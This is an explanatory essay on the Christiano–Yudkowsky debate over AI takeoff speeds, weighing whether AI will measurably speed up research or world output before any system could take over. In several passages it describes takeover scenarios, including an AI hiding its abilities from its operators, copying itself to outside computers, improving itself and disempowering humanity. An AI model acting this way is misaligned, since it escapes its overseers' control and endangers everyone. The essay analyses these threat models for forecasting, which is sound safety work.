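# Whether AI will transform science and the economy before any system could take over

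## What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about

In discussions of artificial intelligence, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how long that period will last and how it will look from outside. Part of the argument is whether AI will greatly speed up research and economic growth some time before any AI system could seize control from humans, or whether a system that could seize control will arrive while the world still looks ordinary. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both worked for many years on the risks of advanced AI, set out opposing views on this in a series of exchanges between 2018 and 2022.

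A takeover-capable system is an AI system, or a group of them, that could permanently disempower humanity if it tried, whether or not it would try. A transformation is a large, measurable speed-up of research or economic growth caused by AI. The measure has to be specified, because research might speed up years before incomes do. The gap is the time from a specified transformation to the first takeover-capable system, and it is negative if the system comes first. World output is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year.

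Writers use "slow" and "fast" takeoff in two ways, which causes confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts lists alongside Christiano's, classified takeoffs by duration: minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast if it does not. A takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense could therefore last only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

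### The two men and their texts

Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, he then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) covered his appointment to the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. Yudkowsky is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, by his own count, had been working on the alignment problem for twenty-one years in 2022.

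*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) traces the disagreement to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution like the agricultural and industrial ones, unfolding over decades as each invention helped people make the next. Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Christiano later took up the gradualist side, but he told Alexander that he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

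Christiano's main statement of the case is *Takeoff speeds* (24 February 2018), which argues from two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability) before anybody builds AGI itself. The second is that the slightly worse version would already change the world almost as much. If both premises hold, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that earlier systems have already transformed.

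On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through that essay on a Discord chat server, writing objections section by section, and the two men then argued live for the rest of the evening. Neither persuaded the other. Alexander published his summary for outsiders on 4 April 2022. In *AGI ruin*, published on 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) listed 43 points on why AGI will probably kill everyone. Christiano (2022) replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He warned that he was stating the disagreements mostly without argument, so the reply is the source for what he believes, but most of his reasons are in the 2018 essay.

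### What Christiano claimed in 2022

In Yudkowsky's examples, an AI system easily builds nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) and uses it to overpower humanity after a single failure by its developers. Christiano addresses these examples in disagreement 2 of his reply. He grants that this would happen if someone magically received an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, but he thinks the scenario is very unlikely. He writes that by the time any system can win decisively with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either "kill humans in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research and development.

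Disagreement 2 is an either-or claim, and readers often remember only the agreeable half. Suppose that an AI without great scientific ability seizes control using hacked infrastructure and armed drones, while research and growth are still on trend. Disagreement 2 would be true, because humans would have died in a boring way before anyone had nanotechnology. Yet the takeover-capable system would have come before any transformation, so the gap would be negative. The claim rules out quiet years followed by a takeover with molecular machines, but it leaves open whether people see a transformation beforehand, so it is much weaker than the claim that prosperity comes first.

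A commenter under Christiano's reply made nearly the same point. The commenter observed that Yudkowsky's stories tend to feature a system far more capable than it needs to be, when they should be about the first system powerful enough to attempt a takeover. Fixing the stories requires imagining either that a weaker system becomes dangerous or that humans already have aligned systems nearly as strong as the new dangerous one. Only the second option implies that much has changed by the time the dangerous system appears.

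In disagreement 22, Christiano comes closer to saying that transformation comes first. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to be very alien and to understand many things about the world that humans do not. Christiano finds this unclear. He adds that AI systems have "huge structural advantages", chiefly high speed and low cost, which should let them transform the world well before they need a superhuman understanding of most of it or better tricks for thinking. At that stage they may still be worse than humans in many important ways.

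Christiano had also written, in parentheses, that such systems would make human work on alignment obsolete. When another researcher objected in the comments that this was a high bar, Christiano agreed that the claim was incorrect, but he still expected the systems' contribution to be large relative to the human one. He did not withdraw his claim about a transformative effect on the world.

Even so, disagreement 22 puts transformation before superhuman understanding, not necessarily before takeover-capable systems. The latter conclusion also requires that speed and low cost be enough to transform research but not enough to disempower humanity. That may well be true, since developers would train and equip these systems to do research, while people would resist a takeover. But a large staff of fast, cheap and competent AI workers could also be dangerous, and much of the dispute depends on how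 much more a takeover requires.

### What Yudkowsky expects instead

Christiano's essay had said that believers in fast takeoff expect growth to leap from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky replied in the 2021 comments that he expected no such boom. He expected growth to stay at 5% a year, and then everybody to die within about three seconds. The 5% is a loose figure, since Alexander puts the present doubling time of world output at about 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. Yudkowsky was clearer in another comment, where he said he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly.

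Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems related to the final one would exist, and that one could always look back and find precursors. But he argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have 10% of the effect. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal about progress on a benchmark. Society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200, although the rate of growth is the same.

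Several mechanisms could keep AI from transforming the economy before a system could take over. One is deployment lag, the delay between a system being able to do a job and its doing that job widely. Yudkowsky argued that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time goes to bureaucracy, so an AI that designed vaccines better would change little. A step that limits the whole process and that nobody can speed up is called a bottleneck; the usual examples are clinical trials and building permits. Regulators can delay a product this way, but a hostile system would not wait for their approval. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

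Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to do nothing alarming, while one that could hide everything would have reason to act. An AI's behaviour could therefore also change suddenly even if its ability to hide its actions had grown smoothly.

The remaining mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Yudkowsky calls the explosive form "FOOM". He and Christiano both accept a milder form, the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of producing better ones. In one of Yudkowsky's sketches, the process starts in internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company. A model helps with experiments, the next version works on its own successor, and a later one realises that it should hide its abilities, copies itself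 to outside computers and keeps improving until it far exceeds any human. Yudkowsky insisted that this was only one way things could go, and that refuting the sketch would not refute his view.

Even in this picture, Yudkowsky allowed that things might "feel crazy" within the field of AI, and that the end might come less than four years later, well before world output had doubled. News of startling AI systems is therefore weak evidence against him. Evidence that such systems had sharply sped up research or economic growth overall would be much stronger.

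*AGI Ruin*, the text Christiano was answering, makes no prediction about growth in the years before an AI takeover, but several of its points concern speed and suddenness. In point 1, Yudkowsky notes that AlphaZero, a game-playing system, passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and he warns that events need not leave people time to react. In point 2, he describes losing to a powerful enough system as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. He also says that many alignment problems will not appear in weaker, safer systems (point 13) and that fast gains in ability are likely (point 15).

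All of that is compatible with a world that weaker AI has already enriched. In point 3, Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn many things from systems too weak to kill them. In point 7, he mentions weak systems that do "cool" things, such as supplying scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, and objects only that none of this would stop another laboratory from destroying the world months later. In point 4, the leading developer's ability to destroy the world spreads to five others within two years, so he does not assume that the world ends as soon as one developer can destroy it. The list is about whether humanity survives the dangerous system. The claim that little will have changed before that system arrives comes from the 2021 comments.

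### How much they agree on

Someone who knew only the labels might expect Christiano to be describing a safe and orderly future. Four of his agreements show otherwise.

In agreement 2, Christiano accepts that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, and that there will probably be no strong consensus about this until they pose a meaningful existential risk each year. He writes that there is "not necessarily any 'fire alarm'". So AI could transform science and the economy first, and people might still not take it as a warning.

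In Agreement 7, Christiano sees a good chance of an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently disempower humans who have little opportunity to resist. He adds that the time between a world where AI takes part only in research and one where it controls everything, including killer robots, seems to be less than a year. The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer prevent a takeover, even if it hasn't happened yet. If a takeover can follow the research-only stage so soon, that point may already have passed while most of the economy still looks familiar.

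In agreement 8, Christiano thinks most intellectuals greatly overestimate how long AI will take to get from "large impact on the world" to "unrecognizably transformed world". He expects this to take years rather than decades, with a real chance of months. One reason he gives, in agreement 10, is that there are probably no strong technological hurdles around the human level, and AI could go from doing a tiny minority of all intellectual work to doing a large majority of it over a few years.

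These intervals suggest how short the gap could be on Christiano's view, though they don't measure it directly, since neither ends with the arrival of a system capable of takeover. Even if he is right about the order, there might be only a year or two between an obvious speed-up and a system that could take over, or less if the interval in agreement 8 turns out to be months.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to become far more capable than humans, and both think that it could take over and that the last stage may be abrupt. They disagree about whether systems just short of being able to take over will already have measurably changed research or the economy. They also differ in confidence. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Yudkowsky described the absence of any four-year doubling beforehand as "massively overdetermined", meaning that he saw several independent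 reasons for it, each sufficient alone. Evidence that moved a neutral reader to even odds would count against both of them, but considerably more against Yudkowsky.

### How to judge the order

Before comparing Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions, we need to define how to measure changes in science and the economy. Research might double its pace in a year when world output hardly changes, and each man could then claim to have been right. Once the measures are fixed, we can write down what each view predicts for the years before a takeover-capable system exists and see where the predictions differ.

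The central argument, that weaker systems arrive earlier and matter almost as much, then needs testing against cases where technology did and did not behave that way. Even if it holds, it is little help in estimating the length of the gap, which depends on how quickly AI research accelerates itself and how quickly new abilities reach the economy and the rest of science. A takeover-capable system might also arrive without its abilities having been visible, because they were concealed or because a developer kept the system inside the company. The probability supported by the general argument has to be lowered to account for that chance. Putting a probability on each order of events requires all of these estimates.

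## Choosing what counts as transformation and as the ability to take over

Determining whether transformation or takeover comes first requires a date for each. Most people in the debate have dated transformation by world output, because Christiano did so in 2018. Other reasonable measures are the pace of AI research, the pace of other science, and the money people invest in AI or earn from it.

### The doubling test

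Christiano's test is whether world output doubles within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. If output doubles in n years at a steady rate, annual growth is 2^(1/n) − 1. That is about 9% a year for a doubling in eight years, 19% for four, 41% for two and 100% for one. Even the eight-year doubling would require triple today's growth rate of about 3%.

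The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins, but growth can still accelerate steeply. Growth meets this condition if the annual rate doubles every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%, because output grows about 2.2-fold over the four years from 6% to 48%. It does not meet the condition if the rate jumps straight from 3% to 100%.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, argues that a world could fail the test even if AI improved gradually. AI might grow quickly for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, and become visible in total output only when it was about to dominate. In a reply, a writer who is evidently Christiano calculates the boundary between passing and failing. If AI and humans do the same kinds of work, total output is the sum of the two. If AI output also triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when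 AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, raising the total from two units to four. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced about 1% as much as humans, so the total grew from about one unit to two over those four years, with ordinary human growth completing the doubling. The world narrowly passes, but would fail if AI output grew much faster. The writer concedes that some reasonable ways of measuring output will probably give a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how much they value AI research compared with other mental work.

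AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for past cases of failing the test, to see whether failing it would be historically unusual. It used Wikipedia's estimates of world output, most of which come from a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong that goes back a million years. For each date, the researchers worked out how long output had taken to double, then checked whether any earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long.

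They found two exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The three centuries after 1300 were nearly a third exception, but output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and part of the later growth was recovery from a decline.

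Both exceptions rest on a few guesses about prehistoric output, and the records are especially sparse for the older one. But the older one roughly coincides with the start of farming, one of the events people most often compare AI to. The industrial revolution passes the test. A fast takeoff would therefore be rare, but it would have one or two precedents.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection when he argued about the test with Christiano on Discord (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said that a four-year doubling requires three things to happen together. Somebody has to build AI that is useful enough to double the world economy. Businesses have to adopt it nearly everywhere, despite regulation and reluctance. And nobody can build the more general system that ends the world during the four years that the doubling takes.

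He is right about the logic, and it makes a failed test hard to interpret. AI might have improved gradually for a decade but not had four years left in which to spread. The test also has no result if everybody dies while growth is still at 3%, because no one-year doubling ever takes place. Yudkowsky addressed this by offering to count an AI's consumption of the solar system, over a few days, as the first one-year doubling.

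### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Eight months after the search for precedents came out, its corresponding author, Daniel Kokotajlo, argued that people should stop using world output for this purpose. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo 2020) starts from the premise that the point of no return is what matters for planning. AI's abilities would cause both a noticeable rise in growth and a point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar. Kokotajlo defined a noticeable rise as growth of 9% a year or more, which matches Christiano's eight-year doubling.

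Kokotajlo listed ways the point of no return could come first. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be able to become the power behind a political faction. New products also take time because they need testing, factories and customers, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might hoard their best AI instead of selling it. AI persuasion might damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer deal with the problem. He called the list a brainstorm and said the arguments were not conclusive.

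He also described two worlds in which the doubling test is misleading. In one, profitable AI is everywhere, and people are alarmed and have had plenty of smaller failures to learn from, but products take years to spread. The point of no return passes before growth rises, and growth later jumps from 3% to 300%. In the other, a government gathers the country's computing power and suddenly gets a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The system quickly neutralises its opponents, but it is so expensive and restricted that output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one. That world passes Christiano's test even though humans had already lost before growth rose.

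Kokotajlo used European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. He thought non-Western peoples had by then passed their point of no return. But on his graph, world output in 1700 still seemed to be on its ancient trend. The usual date for the start of the industrial revolution is 1760, and growth took off around 1850.

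A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputed the numbers, using population as a rough guide to output. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even 0.14% was historically fast for growth sustained over centuries, since at that rate the population would have grown 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000. On these figures, growth was accelerating well before 1700. The commenter gave a modern equivalent in which US output doubles in 15 years and again in the next seven, and a cautious observer admits that something has changed only at the end of those seven years.

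Kokotajlo replied that 1700 was the first date at which such an observer would have noticed, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. But he accepted that the case supported his argument less than he had thought. Matthew Barnett offered him better evidence in another comment, quoting a textbook by economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They write that adopting technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer requires costly restructuring, so output may even fall at first.

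In a later review of his essay, Kokotajlo stood by it and made the stronger claim that the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated. He reported that Christiano still expected the opposite. One of Christiano's reasons was that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

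His objection to the measure holds without the conquest example, because it requires only that the two delays can differ. It doesn't show which delay is longer. Determining that depends on estimates of how fast AI spreads and how little ability a takeover might require.

### How prices hide growth

Statisticians use prices to add up different goods, so the growth they report depends on which year's prices they use. John Wentworth gives an example with two goods in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). In the first year, people buy three units of apples and three units of brass, each at $1 a unit. Then a discovery cuts the price of brass to ten cents and people buy fifteen units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but grows by about 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones.

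Wentworth argues that official output figures use fairly recent prices, so goods that have become very cheap hardly count. This is how measured US output can be only about six times its 1960 level even though the cost of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion. He thinks the output curve could still look smooth after an enormous jump in AI, because it would mostly reflect whatever AI had not made cheap.

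Commenters under *What do GDP growth curves really mean* raised two objections. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped using a single year's prices in 1996 and now updates them every year, a method called chaining. For apples and brass, the Bureau's formula takes the geometric mean of the two answers, which is about 2.02. This tiny economy therefore doubles within a year by the official method but not at the new prices, so the result of a test that depends on doublings can change with the method used.

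The other objection is that cheap goods should have little weight in GDP. If people still badly wanted more brass, its price would have fallen less and it would have kept more of its weight. Wentworth agreed that this matters for measuring welfare, but he was concerned with forecasting. A smooth GDP curve is poor evidence that technology has advanced smoothly, whether or not the weights are fair. The economist Philip Trammell goes further and argues that once general-purpose robots can replicate themselves, prosperity could explode without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse.

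The problem has already come up with AI. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) reports estimates by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that US production of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Better algorithms contributed most, ahead of new data centres and more efficient hardware. But in ordinary dollars, the AI sector came to about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of US output. Revenue grows only moderately because the price of each unit keeps falling, according to the newsletter Import AI.

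A forecaster who used the quality-adjusted figure would have to conclude that transformation has already happened. That seems wrong, because the figure measures how fast the supply of AI is growing, not how much people gain from it. But it does show that dollar output can miss very rapid change. It is also hard to tell how much of any growth AI has caused. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the US industries using AI most intensively do not have the largest productivity gains, which they would be expected to have if AI were driving overall productivity growth.

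### Research, science and money

The pace of AI research should change earlier than world output, because developers can use their own systems without waiting for customers or regulators. It is also more directly tied to the danger, since faster AI research brings a takeover-capable system nearer. In 2021 Christiano proposed watching for AI that makes humans and AI together twice as good at advancing AI further. Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow tool would count if it helped researchers write in one month a paper that would otherwise have taken two. Christiano said it would not, because the whole field has to achieve twice as much, despite all its real bottlenecks.

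Yudkowsky then asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, which falls over time, or the quality of the results that a fixed budget buys. Yudkowsky said that the first would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important. The main weakness of this measure is that it has no agreed unit. Developers also hold most of the data, so outsiders may hear about a doubling late, or only in the developers' own terms.

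In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson measures AI's ability directly rather than through adoption or prices. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This definition helps describe how fast AI improves, but AI could advance through much of that range before anyone outside the field noticed a difference.

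The pace of science as a whole is the most natural measure for testing Christiano's 2022 claim that AI will have "radically advanced" human research and development. But a tool can transform one step of the work without changing the rest. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. By 2021 it was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes, but in his view it had not affected the wider world much. Counting papers would overstate progress, because AI makes papers easier to write. New medicines and working machines are better evidence, but they appear years after the discoveries behind them.

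Money is the easiest of the four to observe. In 2021, Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on what he meant by things getting "crazy", and Christiano named hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google on automating AI research, and trillions across the industry. He estimated that annual spending at the time was roughly $10 billion on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. Yudkowsky replied that the market values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel. Kokotajlo thought that the share prices of AI companies were a significantly better measure than world output, though still not a great one. Investment mostly reflects what people expect AI to do. Revenue is stronger evidence because customers are already paying for AI, but they can pay a great deal for something that doesn't speed up research or growth.

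### Three dates for a takeover

People who give a date for AI takeover may mean when a system becomes able to take over, when humans can no longer stop it, or when it seizes control.

A system may never use its ability to take over, so there may be no event that shows when it gained that ability. The ability also depends on the opposition. A system that could defeat an unprepared world might fail against one with strong defences and friendly AI.

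Forecasters can also define the ability to take over very strictly. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when "self-sufficient AI" will arrive, meaning AI with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep expanding if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks an AI that meant to drive humanity extinct would need to be self-sufficient, and she regards this as a late milestone. She thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. But he accepts that AI could run a society by directing humans through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if the humans put up with it. An AI that ruled over human workers would have disempowered humanity without being self-sufficient, so requiring self-sufficiency could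 move the date of takeover back by ten years or more and make transformation much more likely to come first.

The point of no return can come before or after the ability to take over appears. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defines it as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the power to reduce it significantly. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers will soon release their own. It is already too late, even if the conquest takes years. In another, the point of no return comes before any system could take over, because weak and narrow AI systems earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development.

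The date after which nobody can prevent a takeover matters most to somebody deciding when to act, but it is also the hardest to identify. A LessWrong commenter on *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over* objected that people lose influence continuously, so any single date is only an approximation. Kokotajlo had mentioned gradual loss in the post, but the commenter thought he had treated it as an afterthought. The takeover itself would be much easier to date, but it could come years after the last chance to prevent it.

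### One history with two answers

Suppose that AI doubles the overall pace of AI research by the end of year 1. By the end of year 3, one company has a system that could disempower humanity if it tried. By the end of year 4, copies of it run in so many places that humans could no longer stop it. World output grows at 3% a year until the end of year 5, then at 19% a year for four years, which doubles it by the end of year 9. The system seizes control at the end of year 10, and output then doubles within a year. The table gives the years from each transformation to each kind of takeover, with a minus sign where takeover comes first.

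| Transformation | Ability (year 3) | Point of no return (year 4) | Seizure of control (year 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research at double pace (year 1) | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| World output doubled in four years (year 9) | −6 | −5 | 1 |

In this history, AI research was transformed two years before AI could take over, and world output was transformed six years after. A forecast of "transformation first" would therefore be right if the forecaster meant AI research and wrong if they meant world output. The history also passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, although humans lost the power to prevent the takeover before growth had risen at all.

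Any forecast of the order therefore needs to state both definitions and say whether the date of a transformation is when the speed-up begins or when the doubling is complete. "AI will transform the world before it can take over" is too vague to be right or wrong. A version specific enough to dispute is that the AI field will be progressing at twice the pace it would without AI at least a year before any system could disempower humanity if it tried.

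## What each view predicts for the years before

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent the last two hours of their September 2021 conversation looking for something they would predict differently before the world ended. They tried again that November in the comments under the published transcript. They produced a fair number of forecasts that anyone can check, but few clearly distinguish the two views.

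### Gradual gains in every field

Christiano expected AI to become useful by small steps in each field it entered. Once its output in a field matched that of humans, the speed of change would depend on how long AI took to become twice as useful again, which he guessed would be about a year, not weeks. Suppose human researchers make one unit of progress a year, while AI makes an eighth of a unit and doubles its contribution annually. Total annual progress grows by 11% in the first year, then by 20%, 33% and 50%, and AI's contribution matches the humans' at the end of the third year. Progress would therefore visibly accelerate before AI did most of the work.

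Christiano's nearest-term example was programming. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and thought they would speed up coding very significantly before any system could take over. Yudkowsky thought that Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, was surprisingly good and had appeared suddenly. Christiano answered that it was a far better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. He guessed that annual income from Codex would climb quickly to under $10 million and then double every year (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Starting from $10 million in 2021, it would reach about $320 million in 2026 and $10 billion in 2031. Income far above those amounts would be the kind of jump he did not expect.

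He also guessed that machine translation was worth perhaps $100 million a year and that this would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. More generally, he expected almost all AI profits to come from areas that had been nearly as profitable a few years earlier.

As AI became more useful, he expected annual spending on AI and hardware research to rise from roughly $110 billion to trillions of dollars. Investors would supply much of the money in the hope of future profits, but he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Google was then about 1% of the US economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would make up 10–20%. Chip makers would expand enormously and bid up the price of whatever they needed. Steel production would stay flat or fall, because manufacturers would put their new capacity into computers.

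AI would also take over AI research a piece at a time. Once AI had doubled the pace of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the time it matched their speed, just as human culture overtook biological evolution when the two were moving at similar speeds. His prediction did not depend on humans and AI working together.

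### Useful products, flat growth and an odd prototype

Yudkowsky thought AI could become widely used before any takeover. Christiano asked him what the world might look like in ten years if AI had become important but nobody had built AGI. Yudkowsky named companion chatbots, a much better Codex, and self-driving cars, since ten years is long enough for regulators in many countries to approve the cars. He thought the chatbots could be causing a loud moral panic and earning $100 billion a year. He could also see neural networks becoming as common by 2035 as computers were in 1995 or 2005, if the world lasted that long.

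He expected these products in places where regulators would not stop them. He argued that most of the cost of aircraft and medicines is regulatory, and that building houses is illegal in many places, so a slightly cleverer design changes little. He thought AI might escape regulation as Bitcoin had. Governments had already outlawed an earlier digital currency, and a version that was 10% better would have failed, but regulators did not stop Bitcoin before it reached a trillion dollars and attracted huge amounts of electricity and computing hardware. He imagined a copied language model persuading hundreds of millions of susceptible people to give away much of their income, though he said this was not what he mainly expected.

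Christiano thought there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines. He expected some governments to refuse to let people build them, but thought it improbable that all would. Yudkowsky replied that every developed country rejects open borders, so governments can all make the same mistake.

Yudkowsky's most distinctive forecast is that the system that ends the world need not have a predecessor that contained 90% of its technology and earned a trillion dollars. He compared it to the Wright brothers' aircraft, which owed little to the money others were spending on vehicles in general, and to the first atomic pile, which was a small part of military research. The company that built the dangerous system might be able to use the same technology for a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before the car could go on sale.

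Christiano, by contrast, expected that earlier systems would be able to do practically the same thing as the final one, whatever that was. If the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and that earlier system would have set off the explosion. He also thought that if a world-ending system could come from nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes come from nowhere too. He eventually concluded that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to hold such products back even where the technology was good enough.

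### Ten per cent growth "before doom"

Christiano proposed a test that both men could recognise. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before AI ended the world, although he admitted it might happen too late to be much help. Growth at the time was 3–4% a year, and the highest recent figure he could find was 5.5%, for 2006–2007.

Yudkowsky did not want to count a year of 10% growth that only made up for a pandemic. He thought 10% growth would be hard to achieve with AI, unless somebody used an advanced language model to fake a wave of public support for building houses. But he conceded that his view allowed for the possibility of AI entering enough separate industries to produce 10% growth. If that happened, he would say it looked much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

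A year of 10% growth is only a little faster than the pace needed to double the economy in eight years. That is well short of the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, so he could be right about the growth figure and still be wrong about the takeoff.

In February 2022, Christiano gave a stricter forecast in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, with automation as the evident cause. Four such years would raise output by at least 46%. The original forecast, which he called "very likely", required a shorter run of growth and set no date, only that the growth come before the end.

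The table sets out the forecasts from both exchanges. "Same line" marks the rows where both men simply extend the existing trend.

| Observable | Christiano expected | Yudkowsky expected | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output over the next few years | Growth close to its recent rate | Growth close to its recent rate | No: same line |
| Scores on established AI benchmarks | Steady gains | Steady gains, with a break now and then | No: same line, unless many trends break |
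| Income from coding assistants | Under $10 million a year, then doubling yearly | Anything from five years of stagnation to a huge leap in two | Weakly: a sharp jump would favour Yudkowsky |
| Companion chatbots | Below $1 billion a year until self-driving passes $10 billion | Probably $1 billion a year before cars can drive themselves anywhere | Slightly, but neither answer says much about takeover |
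| AI revenue of a few hundred billion dollars a year | Yes, largely by redirecting existing technology budgets | Possible in lightly regulated niches | No: both allow it |
| AI spending and revenue in the trillions | Yes | No at first, though he later allowed for the spending | Yes, but less since he qualified his answer |
| Chip supply | Massive expansion and soaring prices for inputs | Only if AI finds an opening like Bitcoin's | Partly |
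| Automation of AI research | Step by step, with each doubling of pace quicker than the last | Probably no complete automation before the end | Yes |
| A year of 10% world growth caused by AI | Very likely before the end | Hard to reach, but possible | Yes, more clearly than any other row |
| Ancestry of the final system | A plain example of technology already earning trillions | Possibly an odd prototype at the edge of the field | Yes, but only at the end |

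The predictions in the table that best distinguish Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's also take the longest to observe. For most of the 2020s, the news could look much the same whichever of them is right. Automation of AI research is the most useful exception, because it should show up before faster economic growth does.

### Why they could hardly find a bet

Yudkowsky describes his own view as business as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. He says they both make short-term forecasts by extending a straight line because they know this is usually the best method.

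The two views then differ at a time when nobody can collect on a bet. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win the growth bet until doom. When Yudkowsky asked whether anything on his side was observable earlier, Christiano suggested that machine learning might run into obstacles on the way to human-level performance, or that AI might make a sudden leap in some field that people already cared about. Yudkowsky did not adopt either as a firm prediction, but he said that in some sad scenarios it would be slightly useful for Christiano to declare him right six months before the end. The 2045 proposal had the same problem. Yudkowsky would win it once the end looked too close to leave time for four years of fast growth, for example if output grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that such conditions were rather arbitrary, and that Yudkowsky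 could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended.

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky had claimed credit for events that had already happened. In his notes on the 2018 essay, Yudkowsky had written that people who believe such arguments get caught off guard by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Christiano said he had found AlphaGo very unsurprising, and that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Events before the end could confirm Yudkowsky's view only if it ruled out some of what might happen before then. To claim later that events had proved him right, he would have to say beforehand what he expected.

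When two views give an event the same probability, the event gives no reason to favor one over the other. But this does not count against Yudkowsky's view of the end. A theory can be true even if it cannot be tested early, and anyone who has to act before the end would then have to judge it by its arguments.

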